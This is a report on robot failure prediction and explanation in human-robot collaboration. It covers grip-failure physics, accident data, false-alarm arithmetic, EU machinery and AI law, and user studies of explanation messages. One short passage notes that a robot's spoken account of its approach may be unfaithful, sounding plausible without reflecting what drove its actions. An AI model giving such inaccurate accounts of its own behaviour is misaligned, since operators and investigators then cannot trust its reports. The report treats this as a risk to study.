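# Explaining Predicted Failures of Robots That Work Alongside People

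## What does it mean for a robot to predict a failure and explain the prediction?

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a task, often within arm's reach of each other. A robot arm may hold a part while a worker bolts it, pass tools across a bench, or pick up a cup for someone who cannot use their hands. Such robots sometimes fail by dropping the part, missing the cup, or continuing to push when they should have stopped. Some of them have a runtime monitor, software that tracks the robot while it works and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The person nearby learns from the alarm only that something is about to go wrong. A failure explanation adds the reason, as a statement, a picture or a signal.

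### Working within reach of a robot

*Designing for Difference* (2025) defines collaboration as joint action by humans and robots on a shared task with a common goal. *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), which deals with robots in electronics remanufacturing, distinguishes four levels of how closely they work together. In coexistence, the person and the robot do separate work in the same space. In sequential collaboration they take turns on one product, and in parallel collaboration they work on it at the same time. In full collaboration they carry out the same task together, possibly with physical contact, as in handovers and joint carrying. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) discusses handovers in both directions and gives carrying a heavy table as a case where both partners control one object. Participants in its user study helped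 the robot when they expected it to fail, which suggests that people already predict robot failures by eye. A monitor is useful when people would notice the problem too late or cannot see it, as with a film of oil or a drop in gripping force.

The safety standards use a broader definition. Packaging News' *What's in a name?* reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, dropped the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to applications. IDEC's *The way we talk about industrial robots has changed* explains that a task now counts as collaborative if the operator and the robot application are inside the same safeguarded space while the task runs. They don't need a common goal. This definition is more useful for questions of injury because a falling part can hurt a bystander as badly as a teammate. In this report, "operator"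 means the person who works beside the robot or supervises it, and who can act on its warnings.

Physical work differs from most other uses of AI because the potential for harm is "direct and immediate", as Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues write in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. When an AI gives a wrong answer on a screen, a person has time to check it. The danger from a robot grows with the force it can apply, the weight it carries and the sharpness of its tool, and it is greater when a worker or patient is within reach or there is little time to move away. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard that covers complete robot installations, has separate clauses on contact between moving parts and operators, on power loss, on holding position and on payload settings.

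One old remedy is to keep people and moving robots apart. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a "safeguard mode" in which the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and resumes once the space is clear. This rules out jobs where the robot holds something while a person works on it. The standard's requirements for closer work include a protective stop, which a safety function triggers without waiting for a human decision. According to IBF Solutions, the stop must end all the hazardous machine functions that the protective devices control, and the standard's reduced speed is at most 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, an arm still moves 75 centimetres in three seconds.

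A stop triggered by a learned model differs from a protective stop. Google DeepMind builds its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering the area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Neither kind of stop helps much when a heavy part is already sliding out of a motionless gripper.

### What a 96% success rate leaves over

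The best of these robots now succeed most of the time on real production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The company reports that a humanoid robot running the model succeeded 96% of the time in a pilot test at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) describes the job as picking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and setting them in trays in the order each vehicle needs.

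The number of failures in the other 4% depends on how many attempts a shift contains. If an attempt takes one minute, a figure assumed only for the arithmetic, an eight-hour shift has 480 attempts and about 19 failures, or one every 25 minutes. If failures are independent, any run of 17 attempts has about an even chance of including at least one. At 99.9% success, the same station would fail about once in two shifts. РБК-Україна's *Роботи опановують людську моторику* points out that people hardly ever err at such monotonous work and that 99.9% across all scenarios is very hard for a general-purpose robot to reach. DeepMind's staff seem to agree. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the company's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, and Parada, its head of robotics, describes a choice between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability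 to do many kinds of task.

The 4% is a failure rate, not an injury rate. A bracket in the wrong slot delays somebody by a few seconds, but 19 failures a shift would be intolerable if each one dropped a heavy object on somebody's arms. According to Infobae, DeepMind also reports that a new method of checking the robot's reasoning as it acts raised safe task completion by 43% when people were nearby. That is a relative gain, so we can't tell from it how many runs remained unsafe.

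### A housing, a worker and three seconds

At a hypothetical workstation, a robot arm holds a 12 kg metal housing while a worker fastens bolts from below. Two rubber-faced jaws press on the sides of the housing, and friction alone keeps it up. The monitor predicts that the jaws will lose their grip in three seconds.

Those three seconds are the lead time, the time between the alarm and the failure it predicts. The worker will get little more time than that, because if the housing hangs half a metre above their forearms, it will hit them about a third of a second after it starts to fall, at roughly 3 metres per second. Delays in the system use up part of the three seconds. Gemini Robotics 2.5, for example, runs on cloud servers, which UA.News notes adds latency.

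Why might the grip fail? The housing stays up as long as

2μF ≥ mg

where F is the force with which each jaw presses, μ is the coefficient of friction between rubber and metal, m is the mass of the housing and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). The weight on the right-hand side is 118 newtons. Say the robot presses with 150 newtons per jaw and μ is 0.5. Friction can then carry up to 150 newtons, a comfortable margin. Three quite different faults can use that margin up:

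| Situation | Most that friction can carry | Weight of the part |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as planned | 150 N | 118 N |
| Oily surface, μ falls to 0.3 | 90 N | 118 N |
| Part heavier than expected, 16 kg | 150 N | 157 N |
| Faulty force sensor: reads 150 N per jaw, true value 110 N | 110 N | 118 N |

We assume that the soft pads creep before they let go, and that this creep gives the monitor its three seconds of warning. The creep looks much the same in all three cases.

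The worker should also start the same way in each case, by pulling both arms out from under the housing and not trying to catch it. The next steps differ. If the surface is oily, gripping harder, at about 200 newtons per jaw, would hold the housing long enough for the arm to set it down. The worker should then wipe the housing and the pads before the robot grips again.

If the part is too heavy, wiping it won't help. A slightly firmer grip would hold it in this case too, but the arm may be carrying more than its rated load. The worker should keep clear until the housing is on a solid support, and then find out why it weighs four kilograms more than expected. It could be the wrong variant, or still have a fixture attached. Someone has to correct the payload setting or bring a hoist before the next lift.

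If the force sensor is faulty, the worker can't rely on commanding the robot to squeeze harder, because the controller measures grip force with that same sensor. The worker should stay clear, have the housing supported without relying on the grip, and take the robot out of service until a technician has checked the sensor. The sensor may also drop out and read near zero while the jaws press as hard as ever. The alarm is then a false alarm, meaning that the run would have succeeded without intervention. The robot should still come out of service, particularly if the same sensor limits how hard the jaws can close on a hand.

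### Predicting, detecting, diagnosing, explaining

People often run together four activities that the housing keeps apart.

A failure prediction is a warning, given before the failure happens, that the robot will probably not complete its current action or task safely. Detection identifies a failure already under way, such as a housing in free fall. Many current systems do something closer to detection. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that checks whether a step has succeeded and suggests corrections. On "moment finding", which means locating the instant when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model is 91.3% accurate and misses by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of about one second may be acceptable for deciding when to start the next step, but it is large for a warning with a lead time of three seconds.

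Whether an alarm is a prediction or a detection depends on what counts as the failure. The monitor at the workstation detects creep and predicts a drop, but a plant that treated any creep as a failure would call the same alarm a detection.

Diagnosis means finding the cause of a failure, and a monitor can predict well without it. A monitor that has learned from past runs which sensor traces tend to come before a drop could correctly give the same alarm for the oil and for the excess weight, without distinguishing between them internally. An engineer can also diagnose a failure without having predicted it, for example by finding oil on the pads an hour after the drop.

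Explanation means getting the reason across to somebody who has to act on it. "Friction coefficient below 0.4" may be a correct diagnosis, but "oil on the housing" is a better explanation for a worker holding a wrench. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) lists the design choices as what the system should communicate, when, and how. For failures, timing distinguishes proactive explanations, given before the failure, from reactive ones, given after it. The paper also cites a review of 370 experiments in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The experiments were not specifically about robot failures, but they are a reason not to assume that people will respond well to a correct message.

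### Three questions behind one "why"

When the worker asks why the alarm went off, the question has at least three readings.

- **The cause:** what in the world will make the grip fail? There is oil on the housing.
- **The evidence:** what made the monitor raise the alarm? The part crept a fraction of a millimetre in half a second, and in past runs creep like that came before a drop.
- **The policy:** why is the robot acting as it is? The policy is the program, often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Here it goes on pressing with 150 newtons because that was enough in training, where all the housings were dry.

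All three answers are true, but they are useful to different people. Someone adjusting the alarm threshold needs the evidence, and someone retraining the robot needs to know about the dry housings. The worker needs to know about the oil, because only that answer gives them a reason to wipe it off.

An explanation can mislead when it answers one question and readers think it answers another. If the grip sensor drops out, for example, a display that reads "grip force too low" is correct about the sensor reading, which did fall, but wrong about the jaws. A worker can't tell from the words alone which one the message describes, and will most likely assume it describes the jaws.

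Commercial systems already offer some answers of this general kind. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the robot can explain its approach while it performs an action. Such an explanation addresses the policy question, but it may not reveal what is about to go wrong. It may also be unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but doesn't report what actually produced the movement.

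A robot's explanation can correctly identify why it won't act and still be wrong about the world. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. In one example, the user asks why the robot cannot open a drawer, and the robot replies that the drawer is already open. The drawer is closed, but the robot's internal record lists it as open, and that entry blocks the action. The user can object that the drawer is closed, and the system then overwrites the record.

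So a reason that is false about the world can still be useful if the user understands that it describes the robot's records and can check it against the drawer in front of them. Besch and colleagues' user has time to do this because the explanation is reactive and a drawer that stays shut hurts nobody. The worker under the housing can't make the same check, because they have only three seconds and cannot see the oil.

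## Why is a warning without a reason not enough in dangerous physical work?

A warning without a reason is often enough for the first second or two. The worker under the housing should pull both arms out whatever the cause, and a buzzer prompts that faster than a sentence does. If a reason is useful, it is useful afterward, when somebody has to decide whether to believe the alarm, deal with a stopped robot that still has 12 kilograms in its jaws, and later find out what went wrong. There are four main arguments that a reason helps with these tasks, some stronger than others. One objection to all of them is that nobody's safety should depend on reading a message.

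### The same standstill, different dangers

When a robot arm stops halfway through handing over a part, the part may have jammed, a metal chip may be covering a sensor, or a cable may have worked loose. These faults look alike to the worker. If the part is jammed, the motors may still be pushing, and the arm may jump when the part comes free. If a chip is covering the sensor, the robot may start moving again as soon as the worker clears it, while the worker's hand is still in the way. A loose cable can make contact again at any time. A worker who tries the wrong fix may therefore put a hand where the robot is about to move.

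People have died doing this sort of job. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, and 17 of those specify the kind. In 12 of the 17, the person was unjamming something, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In one case, a worker was trying to remove debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed them.

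Korean injury records show a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 accidents in which robots injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but during abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. A manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites older Swedish and Japanese studies that found many accidents happened during programming, testing, setup, repair or adjustment.

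Most robot injuries are much less serious. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found that 85% of 1,076 claims involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Six permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost. The researchers classed 76% of the claims as collaborative work, but these did not necessarily involve the new robots that work without fences. The researchers had only one to three sentences about each accident and couldn't tell in 55% of cases whether the robot had a cage. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe accidents in reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots caused mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso.

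This evidence gives only limited support for explanations. The figures are counts and don't include how many hours people spent on each kind of work. Fault clearing presumably takes up a small part of a shift, so its risk per hour is probably high, but nobody can calculate it from these data. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. The accident involving the housing is also not typical, since objects flying off the robot made up only 3% of cases in Korea, while crushing and collisions made up 88%.

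The bigger problem is that Layne's remedy is lockout rather than explanation. In a lockout, the worker cuts the power completely and locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. A worker who does this is far safer whether or not they know what is wrong. An explanation might even do harm if "sensor dirty" sounds like a ten-second job that isn't worth a lockout. The accident data support the narrower claim that many of the worst injuries happen while somebody is dealing with a robot that isn't working normally. A correct reason could reduce guessing and reaching around, provided it comes with the instruction to isolate the power first.

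### Nine true alarms and fifty false ones

The second argument is about whether anyone will act on the alarm. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 handovers and 1% of them would fail. Its runtime monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the handovers that would have succeeded. These figures are invented, but a monitor with these rates would be fairly good.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
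|---|---|---|---|
| Handover would fail | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Handover would succeed | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 58 alarms are true, or 15%. In general, if p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, and f the share of successful runs with a false alarm, then

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the failure rate, p. With a failure rate of 4%, like that of the humanoid in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, 43% of alarms would be true. If engineers then improved the robot until only one handover in 1,000 failed, but didn't change the monitor, fewer than 2% of alarms would be true. So as the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms are false, and the people working beside it have more reason to ignore them.

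Experimental evidence suggests that people do respond this way. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on a manual task while hearing alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. If the worker at the handover station did the same, they would respond to about 15% of alarms and act on one or two of the nine true ones.

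*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) distinguished two habits that an unreliable alarm can damage. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance means carrying on when it doesn't. An alarm that missed events mostly reduced reliance. An alarm with many false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

Wickens and colleagues found less harm from false alarms outside the laboratory when they examined real collision alerts in American air traffic control in 2009. Nearly half of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were neither slower nor less likely to respond. One plausible explanation is that controllers can check the aircraft on radar to see whether an alert makes sense. None of these studies involved robots, and the students in the laboratory risked nothing by ignoring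 an alarm. Still, the contrast suggests that a high false-alarm rate does less damage when people can check the alarms themselves.

A reason can let a worker check an alarm. If the warning is "oil on the left side of the housing", the worker can wipe that spot with a clean cloth once the housing is on a support, but "grip failing" gives the worker nothing to look for. Suppose that such a check confirms the reason after 90% of true alarms and, by mistake, after 10% of false ones. It would confirm about 13 of the 58 alarms, and 8 of those would be true. That makes 62% of confirmed alarms true, compared with 15% of all alarms. Of the 45 or so unconfirmed alarms, about one would be true.

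Because of that one alarm, the check can't determine whether the worker pulls their arms out. They should do that at every alarm, about once in 17 handovers. The check can instead determine whether the robot goes back to work after half a minute or stays idle until a technician arrives.

The calculation also holds only if the check is independent of the monitor. If a faulty force sensor caused the alarm, looking at the force display can't confirm that the danger is real. A reason helps people tell real alarms from false ones only if it points to something they can see, feel or measure in another way.

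A more accurate monitor could achieve much the same without giving reasons. If its false-alarm rate were 0.9% instead of 5%, half of its alarms would be true. A plant that can buy that improvement should probably do so first. But each time the robot itself improves, real failures become rarer, so at the same false-alarm rate a larger share of alarms are false. A reason that workers can check is also useful at any false-alarm rate.

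### When stopping is the hazard

Halting a robot while it lifts a housing over somebody's forearms can create a new risk, although people tend to think of stopping as the safe response to any doubt. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions aren't atomic, a computing term for operations that either finish completely or leave no trace, as a bank transfer can.

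The suspended load is the simplest case, since an oily housing keeps slipping out of the gripper after the robot stops. A surgical arm that stops with its instrument in a patient's abdomen is a harder case. The tip stays still while the tissue around it moves with each breath, so the surgeon may want to take the instrument out. If the robot has lost its camera image but knows the position of its joints, withdrawing along the path of entry may be reasonable. If a joint sensor has failed, the surgeon shouldn't trust the displayed position. If the jaws are still closed on tissue, pulling the instrument out will tear it. The warning "Robot fault, stopped" fits all of these situations, so the surgeon can't use it to decide whether to withdraw the instrument.

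European law addresses the danger that stopping a machine can create. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process quickly "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. It exempts machines on which a stop button wouldn't reduce the risk. It also requires that nothing a machine is holding falls or flies out.

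This is a weaker argument for telling people the reason than it first appears, because engineers can plan the way out in advance. They can choose a gripper that locks mechanically when the power fails, put a catch frame under the housing, or program the arm to lower its load whenever it detects creep. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that plants approve such exits beforehand and test them at random moments by withdrawing the robot's permission to act. If every cause has a planned exit, the robot has to diagnose the fault, but no human has to understand it in time. A person needs the reason only when nobody planned for the failure or when the exit requires human hands. The housing with a faulty force sensor may well be such a case. Surgery will produce many more, because patients differ and engineers can't install safeguards like a catch frame inside the body.

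### Repair, investigation and blame

After an accident or a near miss, someone has to fix the robot, and someone may have to establish who was at fault. The records they work from today often lack detail. In Layne's study, 27% of the descriptions of deaths don't mention the type of robot. For a third of claims in Ohio, Suresh and colleagues couldn't establish whether the robot had power at the time. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* ends its findings by calling for more structured and detailed reports.

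Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift with an AI system that is supposed to brake when a collision is imminent. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure, because the system produced no explanation or record. The company therefore can't know whether to clean a lens or withdraw every forklift of that model.

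A log of what the robot displayed, and when, would also help to assign blame after an accident. Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. Some of those workers may have been reckless, but others may have had no way of knowing that the robot was about to move, and a log would help to tell them apart. A manufacturer could also use the log against a worker, by arguing that a message displayed half a second before the accident was fair warning.

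The case for recording the reasons behind warnings seems strong to us, but it only supports logging them, not showing them to the operator. An investigator can read the log the next day, so it doesn't need to be short. It must be faithful to the system's actual reasons, however, because otherwise it could lead a technician to the wrong part and an inspector to the wrong person.

### The case for leaving human understanding out of it

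Safety engineers can reasonably reply that people may be tired, distracted, new to the job or wearing ear protection. If an injury happens whenever somebody misreads a message, the machine is badly designed. Guards, limits on speed and force, and automatic stops work just as well for someone who understands nothing about the robot.

The Machinery Regulation gives this view legal force by ranking the methods of reducing risk. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then protect people against the risks they couldn't eliminate, and only then inform users about any that remain. An explanation belongs to this last step, so a manufacturer can't use it to make up for a missing guard.

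The historical record also supports the engineers' view. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed, though their study can't separate these from other changes. Explanations of predicted failures can hardly have contributed, since robots rarely gave any during those years. To prevent injuries, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for guards and for collision avoidance that can detect individual hands and feet.

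ISO 10218:2025 puts this approach into practice. Part 1 of the standard covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers its integration into a complete system for a specific job. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes and includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

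Each safety function has to reach a certain reliability, rated in five performance levels from a to e. IBF Solutions lists level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, as the default for both the protective stop and the reduced-speed function. The emergency stop, which works only if somebody notices the danger and presses a button, has the lower default of level c. The Machinery Regulation likewise accepts emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

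At one handover a minute, the monitor from the handover example would miss a failure about every 17 hours. That is 0.06 per hour, or 60,000 times the upper limit for level d. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because most missed failures hurt nobody. But even if only one in 1,000 caused an injury, the monitor would still be 60 times over the limit. It should not replace a protective stop, even if it explains its warnings.

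Automatic protection is also becoming less clumsy than a halt whenever someone enters a fixed zone. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, describe an alternative that works as follows:

1. Two cameras locate the person's joints, and a neural network predicts where each joint will be over the next moments.
2. The software draws a sphere around each predicted position. It sets the size of the spheres by conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to find a margin which the true position will rarely exceed.
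3. At every control step, the robot plans one short piece of its intended movement followed by a braking movement to a complete stop.
4. It carries out this plan only if no part of the robot can touch any part of the person before the robot stands still. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

The person never needs to know about any of this. Thumm and colleagues put the probability of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside level d, with 99.999% confidence. The figure holds for conditions like those of their test, in which the person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. They note that it is necessary but not sufficient for certification. The check also covers only whether the arm can hit the person, so a robot that stands still and drops its load passes, even with a worker under the housing.

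### What is left for a reason to decide

We think the objection holds for the decision to stop, and it also rules out relying on an explanation in the first moments after an alarm. It doesn't hold for decisions made after the robot has stopped. A protective stop can't free a jammed part, and a fence doesn't protect a technician who has to go behind it. People have to make those later decisions, which the accident data suggest are dangerous.

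| Decision | Who or what should make it | What a reason adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before hitting someone | Protective stop | Nothing |
| Get arms and hands clear | Operator, at every alarm | Nothing that arrives in time |
| Hold, lower or release the load | The robot, if engineers planned an exit; otherwise the operator | Which sensors and which grip to trust |
| Reach in to clear a fault | Operator or technician, after isolating the power | Where the fault is and what could still move |
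| Restart | Operator | Whether the cause is gone |
| Keep using the robot | Supervisor or technician | Whether the fault is likely to return |

A reason is most useful in the situations in the lower half of the table, where people usually have minutes rather than seconds to take it in. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve these decisions.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest to imposing a legal duty to explain. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to FEES's *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. The new regulation covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, these machines must communicate what they are going to do and why in a way operators can understand.

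This is a duty to explain plans, so a robot that announces "I am lifting the housing so that you can reach the bolts" would seem to comply, even if it never mentions that the housing is slipping. The regulation requires less for faults. An unsupervised machine whose malfunction could endanger people must give a sound or light signal, and warning devices must be unambiguous and easy to perceive. A buzzer can meet these requirements. People may also disagree about which robots have to explain their plans, because a policy that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes doesn't obviously evolve.

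Other provisions help the operator indirectly. Information for controlling the machine must be easy to understand and must not overload the operator. The instructions must explain what to do after an accident or breakdown and, if blockages are likely, how to clear them safely. After any stop, the machine may restart without a deliberate human action only if this doesn't create a hazard. This rule is directly relevant to the covered sensor. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But these records exist only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for them, and the provision gives an injured worker no right to see them.

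The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including requirements that they be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and that they allow effective human oversight. Lawmakers originally meant these rules to apply to AI safety components in machinery from August 2027. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different list in the act, Section B of Annex I. Little of the act applies directly to products on that list beyond the rule on classification and a provision on testing in real conditions.

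EUROGIP explains that the stated aim was to simplify the rules and avoid overlaps between the two laws. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must reintroduce the AI Act's high-risk requirements by writing them into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. It must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers from lawmakers. Social Europe objects that workers will have no equivalent protection in the meantime. That is right about matters such as training data and quality management, but from January the Machinery Regulation will at least require the comprehensible explanations and the safety records.

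For AI outside machinery, the law firm Cooley says the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded as a safety component in other regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk AI in a surgical robot would therefore come directly under the Act's transparency and oversight rules in August 2028.

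How a manufacturer describes its monitor also matters. Under the Omnibus, AI that serves only for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A monitor that warns about brackets in the wrong slot is probably quality control. Once workers rely on the same software to know when to pull their arms out from under a load, it is hard to see how it could still be only quality control, even if the manufacturer describes it that way.

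## Do people handle robot failures better when the robot explains them?

The Machinery Regulation will require some robots to explain their plans, and in experiments, explanations usually help people handle robot failures. People who hear why a robot failed are better at naming the cause than people who hear only that it failed, and in one study with a real robot they were also better at fixing some of the problems. The benefit depends heavily on the kind of failure and the wording of the message. The experiments involved no real danger, and most of the explanations came only after the failure.

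### A robot that cannot find its screws

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared explanations given after a failure with those given before it. Their robot, a Fetch with a wheeled base and one arm, worked beside a person putting together kits of gearbox parts. It had to drive to a bin, pick up a screw and place it in a caddy. The experimenter made it fail in one of three ways: the bin was empty, the bin moved while the robot was looking for a screw, or the caddy was out of reach.

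The robot's program was a behaviour tree, a structure that divides a task into subgoals and each subgoal into actions. To pick a screw, for example, the robot first has to detect one. Every action ends in success or failure, so the robot can always identify which action failed and which subgoal it belonged to, but not why it failed. The detection action fails in the same way whether the bin is empty or something is blocking the camera, but a helper should refill the bin in the first case and clear the view in the second.

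The researchers added assumption checkers to supply the missing reason. Each is a small runtime monitor inside the tree that tests one condition an action depends on. Some run before an action, some test its result afterwards, and some run continuously. For instance, while the robot looks for a screw, one checker keeps testing whether the head camera's data is up to date. Each checker has a description in words, which serves as the reason when the check fails. The researchers placed all the checkers by hand, so the robot could explain only the problems they had thought of.

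The robot filled in one of three templates:

| Version | When the robot speaks | Template |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | After the failure | "I could not complete my task." |
| Reactive | After the failure | "I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]." |
| Proactive | When a check fails, before the action that would fail | "[Result of the check] so I will not be able to [subgoal]." |

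The researchers filmed all nine combinations of failure and message. Each of 186 online participants watched three of the videos, which together covered every failure and every message once. After each video they chose the cause of the failure from a list. This is the share who chose correctly:

| Failure | No explanation | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
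| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| All three together | 39% | 45% | 73% |

The reactive message barely helped, and in the empty-bin video it misled people. About 52% of those who heard it wrongly concluded that the robot had failed to detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard no explanation. The message was true, because the robot hadn't detected a screw, but the bin had no screws in it.

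People who heard no explanation rated their confidence in their answers at 5.2 out of 7 on average, although 61% of the answers were wrong. This overconfidence can be dangerous around machinery, because a confident person may reach in instead of asking a colleague.

### Was it the earlier warning or the better reason?

LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive systems, and 127 of their 186 participants liked the proactive version best. Trust averaged 3.7 out of 7 with no explanation, 4.1 with the reactive one and 4.5 with the proactive one. But the proactive message came earlier than the reactive one and was also the only one that named the cause of the failure. A robot that said the bin was empty only after it had failed might have done just as well. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have needed to test a late message that named the cause and an early one that didn't.

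The participants' own ratings of the timing suggest that content mattered a good deal. The reactive robot and the robot without an explanation spoke at the same point, after the failure. Yet when asked whether the robot had spoken at an appropriate time, participants gave the reactive one 4.4 out of 7 and the other 3.8, a significant difference. They seem to have rated the timing partly by how useful the message was. (On a second question, whether the robot should have spoken sooner, the two versions didn't differ significantly.)

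A more basic problem with using videos to study timing is that viewers can't act on a warning, and an early warning is valuable because it leaves time to act.

*TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing timing by itself, although its system predicts a person's mistakes rather than a robot's. Participants arranged the seven flat pieces of a tangram puzzle into animal shapes. A camera tracked the pieces and the person's hand, and software forecast where the moving piece would end up. If that part of the animal had no room left for a piece of that type, the system gave an audio and on-screen warning before the person put the piece down. People made significantly fewer mistakes with these early warnings than with warnings after the mistake or with none. They also finished faster on average.

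So an earlier warning can be better even when the stakes are low. But the person warned was also the one about to make the mistake, and could prevent it by moving their hand elsewhere. An operator whose robot is losing its grip can't correct the problem as easily.

### Which facts help a novice

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) varied the content of the message but not its timing. Participants saw pictures of a simulated robot that was supposed to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed because the object was missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other things, or because of an internal fault such as a controller error.

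Every message named the action that had failed, as in "Robot could not find the object." Some messages added context, the circumstance that caused the failure, such as the object being hidden from view. Some added history, the last step that had worked, such as scanning the objects in front of the robot. Messages could include either addition, both or neither, which made four kinds, and a fifth group received no message. The 70 online participants first judged six failures without explanation, then twelve more with their group's message, if it had one. For each failure, they picked a cause and a remedy. The researchers measured each person's improvement with a score that drops when people overlook a cause or name it wrongly.

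Including context in the message made the clearest difference. People identified causes significantly better when the message included context than when there was no message, and also better than when the message lacked context. They chose better remedies with context than with no message. This fits the screw bin result, where a message that named only the failed action helped little.

The evidence for including history in the message is weaker. Das and colleagues recommend it, but the significant difference they report is between messages with history and no message at all. That doesn't show that history adds anything to a message that already names the cause.

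The researchers also compared failures that people could see in the pictures with failures inside the robot's hardware or software, which is more relevant to dangerous work. The fullest message significantly improved people's identification of causes for both kinds of failure, but it significantly improved their choice of remedy only for the internal ones. A worker can't see a faulty force sensor or a thin film of oil on a housing, so we expect a reason to be most useful for faults like these.

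Several features of the study probably made the explanations look more effective than they would be in a workplace. The researchers excluded ten people who had made no errors without help, and they left out faults that a novice couldn't fix. They also showed participants their score after every failure, so people could learn which remedy went with which message. Operators rarely get such prompt feedback.

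In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations. Das and colleagues found no significant difference between these and hand-written ones, and conclude that they worked as well. But with only 12 to 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. On remedies, only the hand-written explanations were significantly better than none.

### Filling a shelf with a real robot

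Choosing a remedy on a form is easier than carrying one out. Besch and colleagues point out that explaining a robot's mistaken belief doesn't necessarily lead to recovery, because the person may have no way to correct that belief. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested explanations in a task where people could fix failures by hand.

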